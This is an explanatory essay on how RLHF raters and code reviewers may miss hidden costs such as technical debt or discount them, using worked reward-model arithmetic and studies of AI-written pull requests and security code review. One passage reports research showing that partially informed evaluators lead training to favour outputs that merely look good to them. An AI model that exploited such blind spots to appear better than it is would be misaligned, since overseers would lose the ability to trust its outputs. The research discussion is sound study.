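# Telling whether AI raters miss a hidden cost or notice it and give it little weight

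## How a missed cost can look like impatience

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. A rater, usually a paid worker, reads two outputs that a system produced for the same request and records which is better, creating a pairwise label. Developers fit a statistical model to many labels and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well under that model.

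Some outputs have a hidden cost, a real drawback that is hard to see when judging them. For example, a program can pass its tests today and be hard to change two years from now. A rater who prefers that program may have missed the later problem, or she may have noticed it and decided that a problem two years away matters little. Her label is the same either way, so an analyst who assumes that raters notice everything will read both cases as impatience, and often infer an implausible degree of it.

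### From pairwise labels to a reward model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, divide RLHF into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on selected prompts and responses. Raters then compare outputs for each prompt, and developers use their labels to train a reward model, a second model that assigns a single number to any response. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

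In its simplest form, an entry in the training data holds a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the one the rater rejected, but no reason for the choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that raters make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

To get from labels to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It uses the logistic function

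L(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

which turns any number into a probability. L(0) is 50%, L(1) is about 73% and L(−1) about 27%. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = L(r(A) − r(B)).

Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. When raters pick A over B 60% of the time, the best-fitting difference is about 0.4, because L(0.4) is about 60%. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between rewards.

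Under this model, each choice probability corresponds to exactly one reward difference, so enough labels should reveal what raters value. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier theoretical analyses assumed evaluators see everything. They prove that when evaluators see only part, training favours whatever looks good to them.

### Technical debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for design or coding choices that save effort today and add maintenance work later. Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, quote a widely accepted definition in which such choices are "expedient in the short term" but can make future changes "more costly or impossible". Developers sometimes take on debt deliberately to meet a deadline, but often they take it on without meaning to.

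AI coding assistants also produce it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 302,600 commits (recorded changes to a code base) from 6,299 public repositories, all with explicit traces of at least one of five AI assistants. They ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each change and counted 484,366 new issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to understand and change. In one example, from the ArchiveBox project, the assistant wrote a block that catches every error and does nothing about it. The program keeps running after an error, and anyone who later looks for the fault has less information to work with.

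The maintainers of ArchiveBox fixed that block within hours. Other issues lasted longer. Of 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues tracked, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. The team describes the common smells as small and easy to overlook in review, but survival alone does not show that anyone overlooked them. An issue that lasts nine months may have escaped every reader, or a maintainer may have seen it and judged it not worth the time to fix. The counts are also approximate, since two of the researchers checked 99 sampled issues by hand and found that about 86% were genuine. The AI-authored commits also removed slightly more smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748).

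### What a discount factor measures

Economists describe the weight people give to the future with a discount factor, δ, which is the share of a cost's weight that remains after each year of delay. With δ = 0.9, a cost of 100 due in one year counts as 90 today, and if it is due in two years, it counts as 81. The yearly discount rate ρ follows from δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11%. Impatient people have a low discount factor and therefore a high discount rate.

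*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces this formula to a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Earlier economists had written at length about the psychology of waiting, including self-restraint, the shortness of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. Samuelson combined all these factors into one parameter, but he called it arbitrary to assume that people behave as the formula requires.

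The compression still causes problems when people estimate δ from behaviour. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence and reserve "time preference" for the preference for having satisfaction sooner. Someone who doubts that a bill will arrive discounts it, but may have no time preference. A person who has never thought of the bill fits neither description well. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk was describing this case in 1889 when he wrote of "all those wants that never come to mind at all". The same problem arises in studies of electrical appliances. In the studies that Frederick and colleagues review, buyers' choices implied yearly discount rates from 17% to 300%, mostly far above market interest rates, and one possible reason is that buyers lacked information about running costs.

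An experimenter can remove much of that doubt by stating the later consequence outright. Becker and colleagues did this with 33 developers at two software companies in Greece. The developers imagined having a spare week on a project. They could build a feature now, or spend five days integrating a library that had a 60% chance of saving maintenance work over the life of the project. Each developer wrote down the smallest saving that would make the library the better choice, for projects of different lengths up to ten years. A saving of about 8.3 days breaks even on average, and the answers ranged from 1 day to 80. At both companies, developers tended to require a larger saving for longer projects, though three developers gave the same answer for every length.

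So some developers discount maintenance even when a questionnaire describes it, and a preference for code with technical debt does not necessarily mean they overlooked it. Why they discount it is less clear. Becker and colleagues say that time preference could explain the answers, but so could a subjective sense of how long a project lasts or different treatment of gains and losses. Some participants also seem to have read the saving as yearly.

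### Two raters who make the same choices

A small model makes the ambiguity exact. A rater compares clean code with indebted code that does the same job. Let b be the visible advantage of the indebted code and c its later maintenance cost, both on the scale of reward differences. Let D be the total weight that a noticed cost receives in the choice. A rater who always notices the cost picks the indebted code with probability

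L(b − Dc).

Other raters notice only sometimes. Let p be the noticing probability, the chance that the rater has detected the cost when choosing. On the occasions when the rater misses it, only the visible advantage affects the choice, and the overall probability of picking the indebted code becomes

pL(b − Dc) + (1 − p)L(b).

In this example, b = 1, c = 3 and the delay is two years. An impatient rater always notices the cost but gives it a fifth of its full weight, so D = 0.2. She weighs an advantage of 1 against a discounted cost of 0.6 and picks the indebted code with probability L(0.4), or 60%.

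An inattentive rater gives the cost full weight, D = 1, whenever it notices the cost. The cost then outweighs the advantage by 2, and the rater picks the indebted code 12% of the time. When the rater misses the cost, it picks the indebted code 73% of the time. If it notices the cost in 21.6% of comparisons, its average rate of picking the indebted code is 0.216 × 0.119 + 0.784 × 0.731, which is again 60%.

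An analyst who has only these choices and assumes full attention solves L(1 − 3D) = 0.60 and gets D = 0.2 for both people. If the analyst also assumes that a cost due at once would count in full, then δ² = 0.2 and the yearly factor δ is 0.447. The implied discount rate is then 1/0.447 − 1, or about 124%. This is the yearly rate that would explain the choices if the rater had noticed every cost and discounted it only for delay. It is correct for the impatient rater, but the inattentive rater's true rate is zero.

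The error carries over into training. A reward model fitted to either rater's labels scores the indebted code about 0.4 above the clean code. The impatient rater does prefer it by that much, but the inattentive rater would place it 2 below the clean code if someone pointed out the cost. The fitted reward therefore has the wrong sign for him, and collecting more of his labels would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

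The noticing probability can describe a group as well as a person. If 21.6% of raters always notice the cost and the rest never do, their pooled labels also come out at 60%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula of the same form to average logistic choices over a rater's possible states of mind. They hypothesize that stress and working conditions bias raters, but have not yet tested this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

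### Raising the cost

The impatient rater and the inattentive rater behave differently when the cost grows. If c rises from 3 to 10 and nothing else changes, the impatient rater weighs a discounted cost of 2 against the advantage of 1 and picks the indebted code 27% of the time. The inattentive rater almost always rejects it when he notices the cost, but he still misses the cost in 78.4% of comparisons, so his rate of picking the indebted code falls only to 57%. However large the cost becomes, that rate cannot fall below (1 − p)L(b).

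When a full-attention model is fitted to the inattentive rater's choices, the implied discount rate is about 124% a year at c = 3 and 276% at c = 10. Steady impatience would give the same rate at both levels, so the increase with the severity of the cost suggests that something else is affecting the choices.

This depends on p staying fixed, which is a strong assumption because a larger cost may well be easier to spot. If the inattentive rater notices the larger cost 63% of the time, his rate drops to 27% and he matches the impatient rater again. More generally, an analyst who lets p vary freely with severity can reproduce the impatient rater's choices at every level with a rater who does not discount at all.

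Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a more general result for a related model. Xing works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of picking an option divided by the chance of rejecting it, and sets them equal to

η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would find after full deliberation, β measures attention, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. For any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and any candidate set of rewards, some combination of β and η fits the data perfectly. More labels of the same kind or a larger reward model would not resolve this ambiguity.

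Xing notes that a comparison can be hard because the two options are close in value or because the difference between them is hidden, and that a near-even split of labels fits both explanations. However, the attention term β in Xing's model does not work quite like p. With no default tendency, weak attention pulls choices towards 50–50, whereas a rater who misses a maintenance cost still sees the visible advantage and so votes with some confidence for the code that has technical debt. A hidden cost can therefore produce a clear majority for the worse option, which is harder to catch than a near-even split.

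Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Most raters prefer the better option in each pair, but raters attend much more closely when comparing B with C, so the log-odds for that pair are five times those of the other pairs. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks B above A.

Some evidence suggests that real labels depart from a single reward scale. Xing analyzed 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare models' answers, and found more circular preference (A over B, B over C, C over A) than sampling noise would explain. Lapses of attention could cause this, but Xing acknowledges that pooling many prompts and voters could too.

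Economists who study shoppers face a similar obstacle and have built consideration-set models, in which a chooser compares only some of the available options. A labelling project can instead collect rater flags, which are explicit marks that an output has a particular problem. These flags give evidence about p beyond the choices themselves.

### Noticing, concern and patience

Even a rater with perfect attention and a low D need not be impatient. The total weight is a product,

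D = w × δ^t,

where t is the delay in years and w is the concern weight, meaning how much a rater who has noticed the cost would mind it if it fell due at once. The impatient rater has w = 1 and δ = 0.447. Consider an unconcerned rater with w = 0.2 and δ = 1. At a two-year delay she makes exactly the same choices as the impatient rater, whatever the size of the cost. She cares little about maintenance whenever it comes.

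Many raters have reason for a low w. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that RLHF labels often come from crowdworkers or contractors, and these raters may never have to maintain the code they compare. But people do not always care less about code they won't have to work on. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Amanatidis and colleagues in which developers were more willing to recommend repaying technical debt when the code belonged to someone else's project. They suggest that people easily see the value of a repair but may have a weaker sense of the effort when someone else will do it.

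An analyst can tell concern from patience by varying the delay. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each rater picks the indebted code, with b = 1 throughout.

| Rater | p | w | δ | c = 3, two years | c = 10, two years | c = 3, due at once | c = 3, four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 1 | 1 | 0.447 | 60% | 27% | 12% | 71% |
| Unconcerned | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 27% | 60% | 60% |
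| Inattentive | 0.216 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 57% | 60% | 60% |

If we again take p as fixed, only the impatient rater responds to the date. But a cost due in four years may be harder to notice than one due tomorrow. The inattentive rater's choices would then change with the delay too, and an analyst would have trouble telling that change from discounting. Real raters presumably combine all three tendencies.

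AI researchers encountered a version of this problem before RLHF became common in language models. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and discounting together from her path through a small map of restaurants. In one case she takes a long way round to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop because she knows it would tempt her, or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program assigns probability to both explanations, and the human judges whom Evans and colleagues recruited also gave a range of explanations. Joint inference retains both explanations when there are too few observed actions to choose between them, as is often the case.

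If raters miss the cost, a developer should make it easier to see, for instance by allowing more time per comparison or showing a code checker's output beside each program. If raters notice the cost but give it little weight, making it more visible won't help much. Somebody then has to decide whether the AI system should follow the time preference of the rater, the user, or the people who will be maintaining the code in two years. A developer might reasonably give the comparison to someone who will have to work with the code later.

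## Duplicated code in AI-written pull requests

Maintainers of an open-source project do have to work later with the code they accept. Much of it arrives as pull requests, which are proposed changes that reviewers discuss before a maintainer merges or rejects them. AI coding agents now open many pull requests, after editing the files and running the tests. A reviewer judges one change at a time, whereas a rater compares two outputs, but when a reviewer accepts flawed code without comment, it is just as hard to tell whether they missed the flaw or noticed it and gave it little weight.

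Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Code, Less Reuse* that reviewers overlook the hidden cost of new code that repeats what the project already contains. They found more repetition in agents' pull requests than in people's, yet less anger and disgust in reviewers' comments on the agents' work. They conclude that technical debt is building up unnoticed. The difference in repetition is reasonable evidence about agents in one project, but the tone of the comments is weak evidence about what reviewers noticed.

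### Scoring duplication

Suppose a project has a function that turns dates into text, and an agent writes a second one with different variable names and a different structure. Both work, so the tests pass. Someone who later fixes a bug in the first function may leave the same bug in the second. Software researchers call such a pair a Type-4 clone, meaning the functions do the same thing but look different. Tools that search for matching text tend to miss these clones, and a reviewer who reads only the changed lines doesn't see the original function.

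Huang and colleagues looked for them with a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers. Functions that do similar things get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are, with a maximum of 1. The redundancy score of a pull request P is

score(P) = max cos(v(f), v(g)),

where v(f) is the vector of a function f that the pull request adds, v(g) is the vector of a function g already in the project, and the maximum runs over all such pairs. If a pull request adds three functions whose closest existing matches score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, its score is 0.9. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum because a single bad duplicate can cause trouble later. They also used a refactoring detector to leave out functions that the author had only moved or renamed.

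The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub, and all were from Python projects with more than 500 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Because scoring every function takes a lot of computing, the team scored only 617 pull requests, all from one project, crewAI. The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a statistically significant difference. Across the full set of 3,858 pull requests, the two groups differed little on conventional measures. Agents added 23.8 lines on average and people 23.0, and most changes by either group had no measurable effect on complexity.

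A score of 0.2867 does not mean that 29% of the agents' code was duplicated. Because the score is a maximum, a pull request with more new functions has more chances to score high. Huang and colleagues do not report correcting for this, so part of the gap may come from agents adding more functions. They acknowledge that crewAI may not represent other projects.

### Debt that stays after merging

Huang and colleagues do not report which pull requests the maintainers merged, so some of the duplicates may never have entered the project. But maintainers do merge flawed code from agents. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code checker on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that the fixes had introduced new problems, mostly code smells. The paper concludes that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality.

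Liu and colleagues found that 22.8% of issues more than nine months old remained unresolved, about the same as the 21.3% of issues less than three months old, so there is little sign that maintainers gradually clear the backlog. These figures may slightly understate persistence, because the team counted an issue as resolved whenever someone deleted or rewrote the file.

Neither study shows that agents leave more debt than people do. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found no agent whose code needed more follow-up work per changed line than people's code in the same projects. Maintainers undid 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another commercial agent. But a duplicate may cause no trouble until someone changes one of the copies, which can easily take longer than 90 days.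 Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, point out that a flaw may never become debt if developers fix it early. They also cite conflicting studies of later maintenance, one linking AI adoption to more rework and another finding no significant difference.

### Friendly comments

To measure reviewers' reactions, Huang and colleagues took the comments on all 3,858 pull requests and removed those by bots. A language model scored each remaining comment for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutrality, and the team averaged the scores for each pull request. Neutral was the most common result for both agents' and people's pull requests. Comments on agents' work scored higher than comments on people's work for neutrality, joy and sadness, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

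The team suggests that because AI-written code looks plausible, reviewers check whether it works and are less careful about the rest. That may well be true, but the team scored duplication only in crewAI, measured tone across many projects, and never checked whether the pull requests with the most duplication drew the friendliest comments. Even if reviewers had objected to every serious duplicate in crewAI, the two averages might look much the same.

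Tone is also a poor measure of approval, because reviewers can be polite about work they go on to reject. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives acceptance rates for AIDev projects with at least 100 stars. Maintainers accepted 82.6% of people's pull requests, 85.8% of Codex's, and between 55% and 75% of those from each of the other four agents.

Reviewers may be polite partly because they are giving instructions to a machine. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests in the same projects. A reviewer who writes "Use the existing date function" has noticed the duplicate, even though the sentence is neutral. Huang and colleagues also warn that the emotion model, which was trained on general English, may misread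 technical discussion.

Many pull requests have no comments to score. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that combined human and AI work received no comments or reviews from anyone but their authors. The average tone of comments therefore describes only the minority of changes that somebody discussed.

### Four reasons for silence

Suppose a pull request contains a duplicate and nobody mentions it. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the reviewer missed it. Their data fit at least three others:

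- The reviewer saw the duplicate and did not mind. Two similar functions may be easier to live with than one shared function that has to serve both purposes.
- The reviewer minded but did not write it down. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, describe a reviewer who corrected an agent's code himself and then merged it. They found such repairs in 7.7% of the 364 merged pull requests they inspected.
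- The reviewer was reacting to something else, such as a useful feature or a trusted contributor. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, studied 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter were the strongest predictors of merging.

A little arithmetic shows why silence cannot settle the matter. Let p be the noticing probability, as before. Let m be the chance that a reviewer who notices the duplicate minds enough to object, and s the chance that a reviewer who objects puts it in writing. The share of duplicates that draw a written complaint is then

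p × m × s.

If reviewers complain about 10% of the duplicates, they may be noticing only 10% and complaining about all of those (p = 0.1, m = s = 1). They may also notice every duplicate but mind only 10% of them (p = 1, m = 0.1, s = 1). Or they may notice half, mind half of those and write down 40% of their objections (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1). From the complaint rate alone, we can conclude only that reviewers notice at least 10% of the duplicates (p ≥ 0.1).

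Reviewers do notice some maintenance problems in AI-written pull requests, though they may still miss most duplicates. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on specific lines in agents' pull requests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists refactoring and coding style among the concerns that such analyses have found, along with documentation, testing and security.

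### Maintainers who had to give a reason

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which it asked reviewers for their reasons. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with an automated grader that tests each solution. Four active maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judged 296 pull requests written by five AI models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They were not told whether a person or a machine had written each one.

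For every rejection, the maintainers named one core reason:

- **Core functionality:** the change does not fix the problem or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the change damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the change is verbose, ignores the project's standards or has similar faults.

The maintainers rejected working code for poor quality, the reason closest to the maintenance costs at issue here. METR found that the share of acceptable solutions hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the later Claude 4 Opus, but many failures shifted from failing the automated tests to having poor code quality alone. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

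Other rejections had nothing to do with maintenance. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that "a meaningful chunk" were due to basic functional errors that the tests had missed. Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told the trade site LeadDev that damage to other code was rarely the reason for rejection. The gap between the grader's decisions and the maintainers' is therefore not a measure of technical debt.

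Maintainers also disagree with one another and with their own projects' past decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's scores, instead of 34.9.

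The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written code about as often as good human-written code. It also corrects only the overall rate, so it doesn't show which rejections another maintainer would have reversed. METR checked the result with a softer criterion, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Scores were again roughly half the grader's.

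METR's reviewers were unusually attentive. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and they had to give a verdict on every change. Peralta and colleagues inspected merged agent pull requests in ordinary projects and found that 79.1% had no visible feedback or repair. That contrast is consistent with everyday reviewers missing things. But the code may differ as much as the attention does, because METR's models had a single attempt at each problem, whereas people often choose everyday agents' tasks and steer them.

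### What a stated reason proves

When a maintainer rejects a change because it repeats an existing function, she has noticed the duplication and counted it against the change. If it was her core reason, it presumably outweighed the visible benefits. In the earlier model, the total weight D of this cost was well above zero.

Her reason is not enough to tell how much of D is concern and how much is patience. She may worry about fixing the same bug twice next year, or she may dislike reading repetitive code today. "Code quality" covers both, and METR's categories have no separate entry for duplication. Some stated reasons do not identify a flaw at all. In one rejection that Nakashima and colleagues describe, a project owner criticised an agent's changes and labelled the pull request "SLOP", which expresses contempt but gives no indication of what a better version would look like.

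A review that doesn't mention duplicated code is much weaker evidence of what the reviewer noticed than one that does. METR asked for only one core reason, so a maintainer who rejected a change for a bug may also have seen duplication. A maintainer who accepted a change may have noticed duplication and thought it minor. Outside such studies, reviewers often give no reason at all. Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests and found no explanatory feedback in 67.9% of them. The share was 69.0% for pull requests written by agents and 62.4% for those written by people.

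Peralta and colleagues could find no reason for 33.1% of the rejections they inspected, even though they had first removed pull requests without human comments and accepted failed tests and the circumstances of closure as evidence. The reviewers had rejected these changes, so they may well have had objections that they never wrote down. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributes 38% of 600 rejected agent pull requests to reviewers abandoning them, which leaves no verdict on the code.

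Huang and colleagues' data could support a better test. Researchers could pick the crewAI pull requests with the highest redundancy scores, confirm by hand which ones contain real duplicates, and count how often a reviewer mentions or removes them. That would give a lower bound on p for this flaw. To learn whether reviewers noticed the duplicates they didn't mention or remove, researchers would have to ask them, run an experiment that directs their attention to duplication, or require a structured flag with every decision.

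## Asking reviewers to look for a particular flaw

Researchers can direct reviewers' attention by asking one group to review a program with no special instructions and another to review the same program while looking for one kind of flaw. If the second group finds the flaw more often, the most likely explanation is that people in the first group could have recognised it but missed it. Economists use similar logic when they tell some shoppers what an appliance costs to run and see whether their choices change.

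Larissa Braz, a software researcher at the University of Zurich, and her colleagues ran two such experiments on security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. A vulnerability puts a reviewer in a similar position to technical debt, because the program works and passes its tests, and any harm comes later.

### A warning after the first review

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recruited 146 people online, mostly software developers, for *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to Java code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers said they wanted to improve code review and did not mention security.

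Each participant received one of two versions of the code at random. In one, the code pasted whatever the user typed into a database query, so an attacker could type text that changed the query. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks. In the other, the code accepted a negative number of holiday days, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money instead of paying. Both flaws come from failing to check the user's input, and the same kind of check would fix either.

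In the first review, 52 of 80 people (65%) found the SQL injection and 14 of 66 (21%) found the negative number. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it this time, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number found it. The remaining 60 people never found the flaw in their version.

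Rereading the code might have helped even without a warning, but the study had no group that reread it without one. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which 76 people found in the first review and nobody found in the second. So rereading alone may do little, but people looking for a vulnerability have a reason to ignore ordinary bugs.

Most people who found the SQL injection on the second look said they had needed a reminder to think about security. One said that "at first I was looking mainly for good programming practices". But a lack of confidence came up three times, from people who had seen the flaw the first time but had not been sure it was a problem. The first-round figures count them as having missed it, so 65% slightly understates how many people noticed it.

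Reviewers who never found the SQL injection mostly said they lacked the knowledge. Those who missed the negative-number vulnerability most often cited lack of attention (10 mentions) and a focus on other aspects of the code (9). Another 8 mentions came from reviewers who had found the ordinary bug and mistaken it for the vulnerability.

The gap between the two flaws is also evidence about noticing. Reviewers who cared little about security would have reason to pass over both, but the odds of finding the SQL injection in the first review were about seven times those of finding the negative number. Braz and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, because many developers have seen SQL injection before and know the pattern. Some participants may also have thought SQL injection was the more serious flaw, so how much they cared about each flaw could explain part of the gap.

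### An instruction before the review

The second experiment compared separate groups, which removes the problem of the second look. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 people to four conditions. All reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered users for a web service and contained two vulnerabilities. After a database error, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now break quickly.

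One group received no special instructions. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security issues and gave them a definition of a vulnerability. Two of these groups also had to work through a checklist, one with 22 questions, some of them irrelevant to the code, and the other with 7, all relevant. Both checklists included a question that pointed towards each planted flaw.

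| Condition | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with 7-question checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues found that the instruction raised the detection rate across both flaws from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. Their report that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability refers to a ratio of odds. The instruction was assigned at random, so the groups should have been equally capable on average. So roughly 43 in every 100 reviewers could have found the password in the log but would not have reported it unprompted.

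The detection rates do not count false alarms. A reviewer told to look for security problems may also flag harmless code, and one who called every line insecure would have a perfect detection rate. The instruction in this experiment was at least milder than the 2021 warning, because it did not tell reviewers that there was anything to find.

The checklists brought no significant improvement, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. For MD5, the group given the shorter checklist did 7 percentage points better than the group given the instruction alone, with a 95% margin of error of about 21 points either way.

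Participants' comments suggest why a checklist might help some people and not others. One reviewer had overlooked the data going into the log, but found it after reading the relevant question and going back. Another had considered the use of MD5 and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". A question about password protection does not help someone who believes the protection is sound. Some participants read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it.

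The noticing probability p therefore depends on both seeing the relevant line and recognising what is wrong with it. An instruction can make people look harder but cannot teach them that MD5 is weak. Reviewers who had the instruction but no checklist and still missed MD5 did so mainly because they lacked knowledge or experience.

### Whether an instruction changes what reviewers care about

When researchers ask reviewers to look for security issues, they also reveal that they think security matters. A reviewer who would have noticed MD5 and let it pass might now write it down. In the earlier formula for written complaints, p × m × s, the instruction could raise m (minding enough to object) and s (putting the objection in writing) as well as p.

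If the instruction left p unchanged, at least 46% of the uninstructed reviewers must also have noticed the password in the log, although only 3% reported it. About 14 of every 15 who noticed it would then not have reported it. For MD5, the figure would be about two in three.

The uninstructed reviewers' own explanations make this unlikely. Those who missed the password in the log mostly said they had focused on something other than security (9 mentions), overlooked the code (6) or lacked the knowledge (4). For MD5, the most common reason was lack of knowledge or experience (10), followed by a focus on other aspects (5) and wrong assumptions about the code (4). But participants gave these reasons after the researchers had shown them the flaws, and they may have found it easier to admit missing a flaw than to admit not caring about it.

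Three people who missed MD5 said that finding such a flaw was not their responsibility. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." This person may have had a low concern weight w, or may never have considered whether MD5 was safe, since they also admitted to knowing little about cryptography. People search less carefully for problems they regard as someone else's job, so low concern for a whole category of flaws can lower p for each flaw in it. Braz and colleagues' explanation, the "mental attitude" hypothesis, covers both a failure to look and a belief that looking is not one's job.

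The order of files in a review affects reviewers' attention, though they have no reason to think a bug less serious because its file comes last. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) cites a controlled experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. Tiredness could make reviewers write fewer comments as well as notice fewer bugs, but how seriously they take a bug is still a less plausible explanation for this result than for the effect of a security instruction.

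Another approach is to ask reviewers what a program does. In *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots*, Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026) gave 37 freelance programmers eight short Python programs and asked how each would behave with a particular input. Six of the programs contained a "blindspot", meaning that the code doesn't behave as its author intended and leaves a vulnerability. The participants believed the study was about understanding code in general. Each question had one right answer, so even a programmer who thought security unimportant had no reason to choose a wrong one.

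The odds of a correct answer were about three and a half times lower for programs with a blindspot. That fits the idea that people overlook such flaws, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the programs with a blindspot were also more complex on average. Those six averaged 3.3 on a standard measure of complexity, while the two without a blindspot each scored 2. The researchers also suspect that some participants used AI tools in another part of the study, a short reasoning test on which 78% got full marks.

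Ivory and colleagues found no detectable effect of programming experience or security knowledge, but many of Braz's participants blamed a lack of knowledge for what they missed. When Braz's teams accounted for many traits at once, the clearer predictor was a habit of thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code, although in 2022 it was significant only for the password in the log. A sample of 37 is too small to settle this. If habit matters most, an instruction may work by getting reviewers to do for one review what some developers already do, and it may need repeating. Ivory and colleagues say the benefits of security prompts are often short-lived.

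Everyday review resembles the uninstructed condition more than the instructed one. *SeRe* (2026) cites a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only 1% of review comments concerned security. That figure alone doesn't show how many flaws the reviewers missed, since most changes may have had none. *SeRe* also cites research in which reviewers often missed SQL injection, which 65% of participants in the 2021 experiment found unprompted. People may be more careful in an experiment than at work.

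An instruction to look for maintenance problems might have a smaller effect, because many reviewers already look for them. One participant in the 2022 experiment missed the password in the log while concentrating on the code's structure and readability. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a finding that 75% of the defects reviewers detect make later development harder without breaking anything now. That figure covers only the defects they found, so they may still have missed most of the maintenance problems in the code, especially those outside the changed lines, such as duplicated functions.

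### Asking which program is more secure

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, had 18 software developers compare pairs of Python programs. For most pairs, the developers judged the programs on a single named criterion, which was correctness, speed or security. Three developers labelled each pair, and the majority decided the answer.

Asking developers which program is more secure, rather than which they prefer, largely removes the effect of their concern and patience on the answer. Neither the total weight D nor the visible advantages should matter. A rater who cares very little about a break-in two years from now can still say which program is more secure if she has noticed a vulnerability in one and none in the other.

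A question of this kind would distinguish the impatient rater in the earlier example from the inattentive one. If they are asked which program will be harder to maintain, the impatient rater always names the indebted code. The inattentive rater names it in the 21.6% of comparisons where he notices the debt, and otherwise calls the programs equal. If a right answer earns one point and a tie earns half a point, the impatient rater scores 100% and the inattentive rater scores about 61%.

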